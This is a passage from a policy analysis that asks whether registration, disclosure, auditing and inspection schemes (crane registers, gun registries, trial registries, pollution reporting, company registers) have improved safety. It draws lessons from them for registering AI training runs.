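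HSE recommended closing the register anyway, saying that its defenders had claimed benefits without giving evidence. That was true, but HSE was much better placed than they were to collect the evidence, because it held the entries and employed the inspectors.

HSE was not a neutral judge either. It had set up the register at a committee's request, and it was now working for a government that wanted fewer regulations. But political pressure to deregulate can't easily explain the first assessment, because HSE predicted no direct safety benefit while it was introducing the scheme and ministers were promising that it would improve safety.

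The government revoked the rules in April 2013, along with an older duty to notify hazardous installations, which newer rules had replaced. The separate duty to have cranes examined stayed in force, and HSE kept working with the industry on guidance about erecting, inspecting and dismantling cranes. In his follow-up to *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, Löfstedt (2013) acknowledged fears that closing the register would reduce protection, and replied that he had never intended to put workers or the public at risk. HSE planned no review of what happened after the closure.

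In 2021 an MP suggested bringing the register back. The minister, Mims Davies, replied that there had been "no demonstrable improvement to tower crane safety" (Hansard, *Written Corrections*, 2021). Her answer leaves open the possibility that the register improved safety in ways that couldn't be shown.

### Could three years have shown an effect?

Suppose tower cranes cause an average of one fatal accident a year without a register, and a register halves this rate. That would be a very large effect for a scheme that only requires a form and a £20 fee. Over three years, we would expect 3 fatal accidents if the register had no effect and 1.5 if it halved the rate.

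Rare, independent accidents follow a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k accidents is m^k × e^(−m) / k!. This gives the following probabilities for three years:

| Fatal accidents in three years | If the register has no effect | If it halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 1 | 15% | 33% |
| 2 | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 13% |
| 4 or more | 35% | 7% |

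By the usual standard, a result is significant if it would occur no more than 5% of the time if the register had no effect. Only zero accidents meets this standard, and only just, at 4.98%. One accident or none would happen about 20% of the time by luck. But a register that halved the accident rate would produce zero accidents only 22% of the time, so an evaluator who insisted on significance would miss this large effect in almost four cases out of five. Two accidents would be almost no evidence, since they are about as likely whether the register halved the rate or had no effect.

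The real numbers were even less favourable. Eight people died in the ten years before the register, two of them in one accident at Battersea, so there were at most seven fatal accidents, or 0.7 a year. At that rate we would expect 2.1 in three years, with a 12% chance of none even if the register did nothing. Even a record of no fatal accidents over those three years would therefore not have been statistically significant. If Guy was right, at least one person had died while the register was in force by November 2011.

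At one accident a year, HSE would have needed about 20 years of data to have a good chance of detecting a halved accident rate. Twelve or fewer accidents in that time would have been a statistically significant fall, and a halved rate would have produced that result 79% of the time. Even this assumes that HSE knew the original rate exactly and that nothing else changed. But at the time of the launch, HSE was also developing standards of competence for the crews that erect cranes and studying the effects of wind, and any of this work could have reduced deaths.

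A register can also be worth its cost even if its effect is too small to detect. If preventing a death is worth £1.5 million, roughly the kind of figure British officials have used, a scheme that costs industry £51,000 a year would pay for itself by preventing one death every 29 years. At the earlier rate of 0.8 deaths a year, that is a reduction of about 4%, which nobody could confirm from the accident record. This makes O'Brien's complaint stronger than HSE allowed. But the same argument would justify almost any cheap rule, so supporters of a rule still need some evidence that it works in the way they claim.

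### Looking for the mechanism

HSE could look for evidence of better-targeted inspections without waiting for accidents. If inspectors had followed up just one notice in a hundred, they would have made about 25 visits a year, and HSE could have checked what they found. HSE was well placed to know whether its own inspectors were using the register, so its failure to find better targeting is much stronger evidence against the register than the lack of a visible fall in deaths. Nobody has shown that the register had no effect on safety, but HSE found neither of the benefits it had looked for, better targeting and public reassurance.

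HSE already had inspectors and legal powers, so a lack of authority doesn't explain this. A more likely reason is that inspectors learned too little from the entries. A tower crane is visible from far away, and a record of its legally required examination gave inspectors little reason to visit one site over another. A register of training runs might be more informative, since training runs aren't visible from the street.

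The same consultation covers a safety rule with a much clearer record. From 1990, construction firms had to provide helmets and make sure that workers wore them. Deaths from head injuries on construction sites fell from an average of 48 a year in the four years before the rule to 14 a year in the four most recent years. Chance can't explain a fall in the four-year total from about 192 to 56, although other improvements over two decades must have contributed. Head injuries were common enough to count, and helmets protect workers without officials having to read any forms. The government revoked this rule along with the crane register, but only because a more general law now required the same protection.

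The crane register itself may have held the best measure of its effect. Every notice had to state whether the examiner had found a dangerous defect. If 4% of notices reported one, that would have been about 100 a year, and a fall to 50 would have been far too large to attribute to chance. HSE could have taken a baseline from the pre-2010 examination reports that firms already had, but it would also have had to check that firms weren't leaving defects out of their notices. The consultation summary gives no figures on defects. According to HSE's *Construction* page, HSE would keep the register's data for seven years and then delete it automatically, so the last entries should have been deleted by 2020.

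## Has registration or disclosure alone ever changed behaviour?

Almost nobody outside HSE looked at the tower crane register, and HSE made little use of it. Three larger schemes better show what a record can do when it is meant to change behaviour by itself. Canada kept a register of rifles and shotguns for the police, American researchers register their clinical trials on a public website, and American factories report the toxic chemicals they release. Researchers disagree about whether the gun registry had any effect. The two public schemes changed behaviour, though less than the headline figures suggest.

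### Canada's long-gun registry

Canadians have had to register handguns since 1934. The Firearms Act of 1995 extended this requirement to rifles and shotguns ("long guns"). Every owner needed a licence by January 2001 and had to register every gun by January 2003. The government estimated that this covered 2.46 million owners and 7.9 million guns, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002).

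Before issuing a licence, officials screened the applicant for signs of danger, and they could refuse or later revoke it. They could have done this without registration, which linked each gun to a licence holder and required officials to approve any transfer to a new owner. Police could use the registry to look up which guns a household had, trace a gun found at a crime scene, and identify which guns to collect from somebody who had lost their licence.

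The programme cost far more than the government had promised. In 1995 the Department of Justice told Parliament that it would spend $119 million and recover $117 million in fees. By 2001–02 it had spent about $688 million and collected about $59 million. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) gives a net cost of $946 million up to March 2005, or about $120 for every gun. That money paid for licensing as well as registration, though opponents called the programme the billion-dollar gun registry. When the government separated the two budgets, it capped registration at $25 million a year, out of about $82 million for the whole programme.

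The registry also contained many errors, partly because officials had accepted incomplete descriptions to encourage owners to register before the deadline. By October 2004, verifiers had confirmed the details of only 27% of registered guns. They then checked almost 142,000 more when owners transferred them, and had to correct the make in 12% of the records, the firing mechanism in 9% and the serial number in 3%. The legal class of the gun, which determines the licence its owner needs, was wrong in only 0.1%.

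A wrong serial number can make a gun untraceable, but the failures to act on the records look worse. When officials revoked a gun's registration, 23% of the notices they posted could not be delivered, and they had no formal process for following up revocations with the police. The auditors did not examine whether the programme had reduced violence, but they noted that its managers reported the number of licences and registrations without showing how these made anyone safer.

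### Homicides before and after

The best-known study of the registry's effect is by Caillin Langmann, a Canadian physician. Langmann (2012), in *Canadian Firearms Legislation and Effects on Homicide 1974 to 2008*, used national homicide figures and three statistical methods. The first fits a line to the years before a law and another to the years after it:

log(homicides / population) = α + β₁T + β₂L + β₃(T × L)

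T is time, and L is 0 before the law and 1 after it. A sudden drop in homicides when the law took effect would make β₂ negative, and a downward change in the trend afterwards would make β₃ negative. Langmann tested the start of licensing in 2001 and of compulsory long-gun registration in 2003 separately, and found no significant benefit from either. He estimated changes of less than 3% in gun killings of spouses, which usually involve a rifle or shotgun.

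He did find a sudden fall in gun homicides in 1998, but homicides without guns were falling too, little of the 1995 law had taken effect, and the result was no longer significant once he allowed for the ageing of the population. Using another method, which searches for years when a trend changes, he found that gun homicides went from falling 2.7% a year to rising 2.3% a year around 2002. The margin of error on the later trend runs from a 4.2% fall to a 9.2% rise, so this is not good evidence that the law did harm.

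Other researchers disagree. Bridges (2004) credited Canada's 1991 gun law with a benefit, using a simple regression on data from the seven years before and the seven years after it. Langmann replied that his own result was more reliable because he used a longer series and adjusted for age. Étienne Blais and colleagues (2011), using provincial data, associated the 1995 law with fewer gun homicides. But that law also introduced licensing and harsher sentences, so even if they are right, the registry may not be the cause.

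The weakness of Langmann's study lies in its data rather than his politics, although Global News called him "a vocal foe of gun-control measures". The law applied to the whole country, so he had no comparison group. When he looked for a gradual change after 1998, he estimated that long-gun homicides had fallen by 78%, but with a p-value of 0.60. If the law had done nothing, an estimate at least that far from zero would still have turned up 60% of the time. A test that can't distinguish a 78% fall from no change would also miss a modest benefit.

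Suppose the registry prevented 5% of Canada's roughly 200 gun homicides a year. That would save 10 lives a year, but chance alone makes a count of 200 vary by about 14 (the square root of 200). Over six years the registry would save 60 lives, against chance variation of about 35 in a total of 1,200. An effect of that size is less than two standard deviations, so it would be borderline detectable even if a researcher knew what the trend would have been without the law.

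Canada's Parliament abolished the long-gun registry in 2012 but kept licensing and handgun registration. The homicide figures that followed are weak evidence either way about the registry's effect. Opponents of the registry pointed out that the homicide rate fell by about 8% in 2013. Gun homicides rose later in the decade, but mostly because of handguns, which owners still had to register.

### Why licensing must be separated from registration

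American gun research shows why it matters whether a study measured licensing or registration. The *Gun Policy Expert-Opinion Tool* from RAND, a research organisation, treats them as different policies. Its licensing law requires people to pass a background check and complete safety training before having a gun. Its version of registration requires sellers to report every sale to an agency, and police may use the records to trace guns or to retrieve them from people who have lost the right to own one. Older reviews often mixed the two. Public Health Law Research describes one that pooled five studies of licensing laws, registration laws or both, so a benefit from screening buyers could have looked like a benefit from keeping a list.

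RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reported only inconclusive evidence on laws that require people to report, record or register gun sales. In January, RAND (2026) released the final scheduled edition of the review, which draws on 207 studies. RAND is now more confident that permit-to-purchase laws, a form of licensing in which buyers must get permission first, may reduce homicides. It announced no similar gain in confidence for registration.

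RAND rates even the evidence for permits as "limited", while safe-storage laws get its highest rating, according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) found no benefit from laws on screening, licensing and training for the overall male suicide rate. Still, the evidence for refusing a gun to a dangerous buyer is better than the evidence for recording who bought one. Recording may still help, since "inconclusive" only means that the studies can't settle the matter.

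### Declaring a trial before the results are in

In a clinical trial, researchers give a treatment to some patients and not to others, usually at random, and compare how they do. They measure many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, and should judge the treatment on one of them, called the primary outcome. If they can choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, a useless drug will often appear to work. For example, if they measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each has a 2.5% chance, by the usual standard, of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

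A public register can prevent researchers from choosing a primary outcome after seeing their results if it requires them to name one in advance. The United States created such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, under a 1997 law. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

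If registration caused the fall, the later trials should contain good results that researchers could no longer present as their main finding. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported success in almost half of these trials, not far below the earlier 57%.

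Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations. Comparing new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos would make success rarer, but about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. Industry support should have made success more common, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some. They could not rule out that better routine care had left less room for a new drug to help. The institute had also become much more involved in running its trials, and researchers had begun to report their methods more fully.

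The data can't separate these causes from registration, because all the registered trials came after the unregistered ones. A stronger study would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, but this sample has no such pairs. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot claim that registration caused the fall.

Of the 25 registered trials in their table, 18 first received funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so the researchers must have planned those trials before they could register them there. Registration couldn't have shaped the original designs, though it could still have limited what the researchers reported if they registered before seeing the results. Much of the improvement may have come from stricter practices that the institute was adopting anyway.

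Registration itself became far more common when journals insisted on it. In 2005, leading medical journals began to refuse unregistered trials. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, reported that its entries rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, between May and October of that year. The 1997 law already required many researchers to register, so the journals' new requirement is the obvious explanation for the rise.

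The same journals were much less strict about whether papers matched their registry entries. For the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against the outcomes the researchers had declared beforehand. Only nine had reported them properly. The team sent correction letters about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. An editor can see in seconds whether a trial has a registration number, but comparing reported outcomes with declared ones takes hours and may embarrass the journal.

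### Results that never arrive

Since 2007, American law has also required the organisations responsible for many trials of drugs and devices to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 1,722 (41%) had met the deadline, and about 64% had posted results at all. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, and organisations that ran many trials complied more often than those that ran few, perhaps because they had staff to handle reporting.

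The researchers could count the missing results because each entry gives a completion date. Anyone can use that date to work out when results are due and list the organisations that are late, as Goldacre's group does. But naming them didn't quickly solve the problem, since DeVito and colleagues found no improvement after mid-2018. The Food and Drug Administration had not fined anyone, though it could have charged late organisations more than $10,000 a day.

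Government funding didn't ensure compliance either. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reviewed 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, with results due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers reported 35 on time, 12 late and 25 not at all. The agency continued to fund new work by some of those who failed to report. The 49% on-time rate is slightly better than the earlier 41%, but the sample is small and covers only publicly funded research, so the comparison can't establish that reporting improved over time.

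These figures help explain the journals' success. A researcher who wants to publish needs the journal's agreement and will register the trial to get it. By the time results are due, the researcher may already have published or lost interest in the trial, and has little to gain from submitting them to the registry.

### Factories and the Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress required industrial plants above a certain size to report their releases of listed chemicals every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports, plant by plant, as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law sets no limit on releases, and companies may estimate theirs without installing monitors.

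Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. At least some companies had a financial reason to respond. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. This comparison is better evidence that disclosure changed behaviour than the national decline is, because tighter air pollution law and a voluntary EPA programme could also have reduced emissions in the 1990s.

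But investors and neighbours see what a company reports, so the company can satisfy them by changing the report without cutting its emissions. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always come with similar falls in measured concentrations. Monitors are few and also pick up chemicals from traffic and other sources, so a mismatch does not prove that a particular plant lied.

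They therefore looked for signs of invented numbers as well. In many natural sets of figures that range over several sizes, low first digits are more common than high ones. Under Benford's law, the share of figures that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The monitor readings followed the expected pattern, but the companies' reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not. Crude estimates and rounding could also explain the mismatch, so it is a reason to check those reports rather than proof of fraud.

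A reporting threshold can also make releases appear to fall more than they have. A plant that uses a listed chemical without manufacturing or processing it must report if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,500 to 9,500 pounds, it can stop reporting, and its releases drop out of the national total even though it may still release 90% as much as before. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that thresholds could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. A compute threshold could mislead in the same way if developers kept their training runs just below it.

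So publicity probably reduced pollution, but by less than the reports imply. Without the monitors, it would have been much harder to tell whether a factory was polluting less or just estimating its pollution more optimistically.

### What a confidential register would keep

Registering plans in advance is most useful when people might otherwise change their story once they know the outcome. A confidential register of training runs could keep this advantage. Before a run, a developer could list the dangerous-capability tests it plans to do and the results that would make it delay release. Officials could later compare this list with the tests it reported. The EU's notice doesn't ask for such a list. Advance registration isn't always necessary, though. Factories report their pollution after the year ends, and fear of bad publicity still seems to have affected them.

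Most outsiders could not read the register if it were confidential. Academics found the switched outcomes and the overdue trials, and investors reacted to the pollution figures. If only officials can see the entries, they have to do this work themselves, and neither HSE nor Canada's firearms officials made much use of their records. A developer would also have no reason to fear embarrassment over an entry the public never sees.

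Outsiders could still refuse to deal with an unregistered developer, even if most of the information stayed secret. A journal editor only needs to know that a trial is on the register. In Hadfield's proposal, customers would check that a model is registered before using it. An authority could publish the names of registered models and keep their size, training methods and test results confidential. The risk of losing customers would give developers a strong commercial reason to register, but not necessarily to report accurately, as the journals' handling of switched outcomes suggests. It would not affect models that a company uses only in-house, because these have no customers.

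More openness also has drawbacks. A company that learns the size and timing of a rival's run may rush its own, possibly by cutting back on safety tests. The authority could reduce this risk by waiting to publish the entry until the run ends or the developer releases the model. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had kept its promises, but too late to influence the run.

If each entry in a confidential register gave the run's expected end date and the date test results were due, officials could use a simple program to list the developers who were late. But this only works for runs already on the register. Journals discover an unregistered clinical trial when the researchers try to publish it, and air monitors can detect chemicals that no factory has reported. An unregistered training run for a company's own use may produce no paper or product that would reveal it.

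## What do inspection and checking add to a register?

Registers often come with inspections, so if accidents fall afterwards, it's hard to tell which of the two caused the drop. The most useful evidence comes from authorities that already knew whom they regulated and checked a random sample of them. These authorities knew about both the checked and the unchecked, so any difference between the two groups must come from the checking.

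### Do inspections prevent injuries?

California's workplace safety regulator randomly picks some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 that the regulator hadn't picked. All had a single site, and each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as its match, had at least ten employees and had gone two years without an inspection. The researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries between 1996 and 2006.

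After an inspection, firms had about 9% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their claims cost 26% less. A few severe injuries can account for much of the cost, so luck probably affects the cost figure more than the injury figure. Inspected firms didn't lose sales or jobs, and they were no more likely to close.

The US Department of Labor rates this evidence as only "moderate" in a review with the same title as the paper. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator randomly selected firms, so they built their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. But injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the difference.

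In a larger study, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a true lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, the study covered 13,251 workplaces with very high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Over four years, workplaces drawn for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, so the researchers estimated that an actual inspection reduced these injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries. An inspection cost about $3,400, which works out at $4,250 for each serious injury prevented.

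The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The estimate may be too low, because OSHA inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces within the following three years. Dividing 3% by the difference in inspection rates (0.80 − 0.24) gives a crude corrected estimate of about 5%. The federal study has the better design and the larger sample, so a benefit of around 5% seems a safer guide than California's 9%.

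That modest gain comes from workplace inspections, where an inspector can often see the hazard and tell the employer to fix it. An inspector of training runs would have to look for dangers that even the developer may not understand.

### Auditors who tell the truth

The pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, already had plenty of reports, but many were false. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to send it an audit every year. The plant hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's air and water pollution. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor and close a plant that filed no audit. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, when an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors can't have taken all the measurements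 at that price.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. From 473 plants that were due for audits, they chose about half at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
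- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

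The researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules, where neither the plants nor the auditors expected them. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed the plant complying.

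Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

The plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

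Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone, for example, wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat measurements would matter less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work.

Of the seven steps from an entry to less harm, the old system failed at the second, truth, which made the third fail too. The board knew the audits were unreliable, so it barely read them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the board did nothing with them. Once the readings were more accurate, the board's existing powers were enough to change what plants did.

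The new auditing rules made the reports more truthful, but they did not get more plants to file. About 30% of the plants in the sample submitted no audit in a typical year, and the difference in filing rates between the two groups was never statistically significant. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or claimed to be exempt, and others took the risk of a penalty.

The trial is relevant to Illinois, which will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, and nobody repeats any of the auditors' work, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. AI auditors may have more of a reputation to protect than firms selling cheap pollution reports. But only a handful of companies will need these audits, so an auditor that loses one client could lose much of its business.

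### Choosing where to inspect

More inspections don't always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second trial in Gujarat, which doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly better than the others. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself.

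When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that the board's choices reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the trial. They also found that the board had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

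Entries can therefore be useful even when the authority already knows every company on the list, if they help it rank the companies for inspection. In the federal programme, OSHA used the injury rates employers reported to choose which workplaces entered the lottery. The defect reports in Britain's crane register could have served the same purpose, but HSE found no sign of better targeting.

### A notice that leads to an inspection

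In 1982 Britain introduced a duty to notify hazardous installations, which the government later revoked along with the crane register. Any business that planned to handle more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance had to notify HSE three months before it started. It had to give its name, address and an inventory of the dangerous materials on the site, and update HSE if the activity grew significantly. HSE also became responsible for enforcing safety law at every notified site, so it at least knew which sites it had to inspect. But the notice didn't have to include an explanation of how the business would prevent an accident.

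The rules that replaced this duty come from a European directive named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. Britain applies it through the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, first made in 1999 and replaced in 2015. These also begin with a notice, but the notice starts a longer process:

1. The operator notifies the authorities of the site and its dangerous substances.
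2. It writes a policy for preventing major accidents.
3. If the quantities are above a second, higher threshold, it submits a safety report. This must identify the major accidents that could happen and demonstrate that the operator has taken the measures necessary to prevent them and limit their effects.
4. The authorities examine the report, tell the operator what they conclude, and inspect the site under a regular programme.
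5. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit the operation.

Under COMAH, the operator of one of the largest new sites has to submit a safety report before construction and wait for the authorities' conclusions. This works much like licensing, while smaller sites face something closer to registration with inspections. Because there are two thresholds, the authorities don't have to examine a full safety report for every warehouse.

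It is hard to show how many accidents this has prevented. The EU has roughly 12,000 Seveso sites, and governments have typically reported around 30 major accidents a year, or about one for every 400 sites. It is unclear whether that is an improvement, because governments only began to report these accidents systematically under the first Seveso directive, so there is no comparable earlier count. Later versions of the directive changed which sites and accidents were covered, and more diligent reporting could make safety look worse when it was improving. The rules also apply to every site above the thresholds, so there is no comparison group of sites that handle the same quantities without being covered.

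The rules don't prevent every accident. In December 2005, an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London injured 43 people. The depot was in COMAH's higher tier, so it was on the authorities' list and had to have a safety report. A gauge stuck while fuel was flowing into a tank, and the switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. One accident can't show that the system as a whole fails, but this one happened even though the authorities knew where the depot was and what it stored.

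The case for COMAH therefore rests mostly on how it works. It gives officials a reason to visit, something to examine and a duty to stop the worst operators, and the inspection trials suggest that such visits do some good. Nobody has measured well how much good they do at chemical plants, where major accidents are far rarer than the injuries in the American studies.

Part of the old notification duty survived. Businesses that store at least 150 tonnes of certain kinds of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode in a fire, now have to notify the local fire authority. This is still only a notice, but the fire service can use it directly, because firefighters who know what is in a burning warehouse can keep their distance.

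### Licences for companies that did not exist

Undercover tests show what can happen when an authority approves an application without checking it. In the United States, a business needs a licence to possess dangerous radioactive sources, which are widely used in hospitals and industry. Some states issue these licences, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues them in the rest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested the system several times.

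In the first test, investigators obtained a genuine licence from the NRC for a company that existed only on paper, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007). Two suppliers then agreed to sell them enough radioactive material to count as dangerous. The investigators also applied in a state that did its own licensing, but withdrew when officials said they would visit the company's office first, as they did with every applicant.

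The NRC suspended licensing that June and issued stricter guidance eleven days later. New applicants would generally have to receive a visit or meet officials in person. The NRC had licensed a company that did not exist, even if it was right to dispute how serious the danger had been. The NRC (2007) said that a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, would have exposed people to about as much radiation as a medical scan if it were made from the devices.

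By the time of the second test, the NRC and the states visited every applicant they didn't know. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that investigators set up three fictitious companies and rented empty premises. Officials visited all three. In two cases, their questions led them to refuse a licence, but in the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances without looking closely at the business. The investigators got the licence and secured commitments for a more dangerous quantity of material than in 2007.

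Three tests are far too few to estimate how often a false applicant would succeed. With one success in three, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But the refusals show that a visit can stop a false applicant, and the third case shows that whether it does depends on what the official does during the visit.

The third test was of the sellers. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used shell companies and forged licences to buy dangerous quantities of radioactive material from two vendors, then refused delivery so that it was returned safely. GAO recommended that vendors confirm every such licence with the regulator. The NRC agreed and drafted a rule, but its commissioners split two to two on it in March 2024 and had taken no further action by March 2026. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), the NRC had not carried out 11 of the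 18 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2012.

The 2022 test suggests a risk in Hadfield's proposal that customers should check whether an AI model is registered. Accepting a certificate from the developer is a weak check. Customers need to look the model up in the authority's own records, as Hadfield envisages, and the authority needs to have checked the entry.

The American system also had a gap in its records, because the NRC and the states tracked licence holders rather than individual radioactive sources. As a result, nobody knew in 2003 how many of these sources there were in the United States (GAO 2003). More than 1,300 incidents of lost, stolen or abandoned sources had occurred since 1998. The NRC later built a national system to track the most dangerous individual sources. New York's list of large AI developers has the same limitation as the older records.

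### The company register that accepted Donald Duck

Britain's company register is a rare chance to see what changes when an authority starts checking entries it had long accepted on trust. Companies House, which keeps the register, used to accept most filings as long as they were complete. People had registered directors under names such as Donald Duck, according to *Kalle Anka i styrelsen*, from the Swedish business site Realtid. A 2023 law gave Companies House powers to question and remove information. From 18 November 2025, directors and the people who control companies also had to prove their identity, with a year's transition for those already on the register.

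By mid-2026, Companies House's clean-up had removed 22,900 documents and 151,000 registered office addresses that companies were misusing, according to National Law Review's *Cleaning House*, a summary of an official report. The High Court closed five companies that had no genuine business but had filed false accounts claiming turnovers of up to £642 million. About half of the abuse on the register was connected with fraud, and another quarter with money laundering, sanctions evasion and other illicit finance.

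After a year, about 90% of live companies had completed the identity checks, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that people had verified their identity for 12.18 million appointments as directors, partners or controllers, and that the checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. That is only about one correction for every 160 appointments, but people with invented identities are unlikely to have come forward to correct them. They are more likely to be at the 11.4% of companies that Companies House was still pursuing.

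Shareflo, a software company, tried to estimate how many companies have false directors. A company with unverified directors can't file its annual statement, so companies with false directors should be late to file. At the start of September 2026, Shareflo found 56,710 companies between one month and a year late, 139% more than a year earlier. Later that month, after it removed companies that had since filed and those whose directors had verified themselves elsewhere, 33,675 remained. Shareflo suspects that some of the directors of these remaining companies don't exist or aren't who they claim to be.

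The method is clever, but the number is at best an upper limit. The same measure would have caught about 24,000 companies in September 2025, before the checks began, so tens of thousands of companies file late for ordinary reasons. Others may have stopped trading or found the new procedure confusing. As Realtid points out, a late filing doesn't prove that a director is false. Somebody would have to investigate a random sample of these companies to find out how many have false directors.

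Companies House can now block suspicious filings instead of waiting for corrections. ABC Money reported that the agency's new detection methods had stopped more than 4,200 of them, including over 2,700 attempts to set up a company. It also reported that courts had convicted 131 defendants of failing to file their annual statements, with unverified identity as an aggravating factor, and had fined them a total of £32,745. The average fine of about £250 would hardly deter a serious fraudster, though losing the use of a company might.

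These figures show that checking made the register more accurate. They don't show that it reduced fraud, because a criminal who can't register a false director may pay a real person to act as one, or forge an identity document. The minister responsible, Liz Lloyd, claimed that the changes were "improving confidence in the register", which is about reassurance rather than fraud. ABC Money cites an estimate that full verification would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year, but that figure values greater transparency and doesn't count prevented losses. With a year of data, Companies House could start to compare reported fraud by companies before and after the checks.

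An authority also has to protect entries after it has checked them. In March 2026, Companies House admitted that a flaw in its website had let users view and change other companies' details since an update the previous October, according to City AM's *Companies House admits security failure was live for six months*. At that point, it had no reports of anyone using the flaw to change a record. Identity checks on people who file documents on a company's behalf will begin in November 2027 at the earliest, as Mondaq's *Company Law* explains. A register of training runs would hold far more sensitive information about far fewer companies, and a rival or a foreign government would have strong reasons to break in.

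### Iraq's declared and undeclared material

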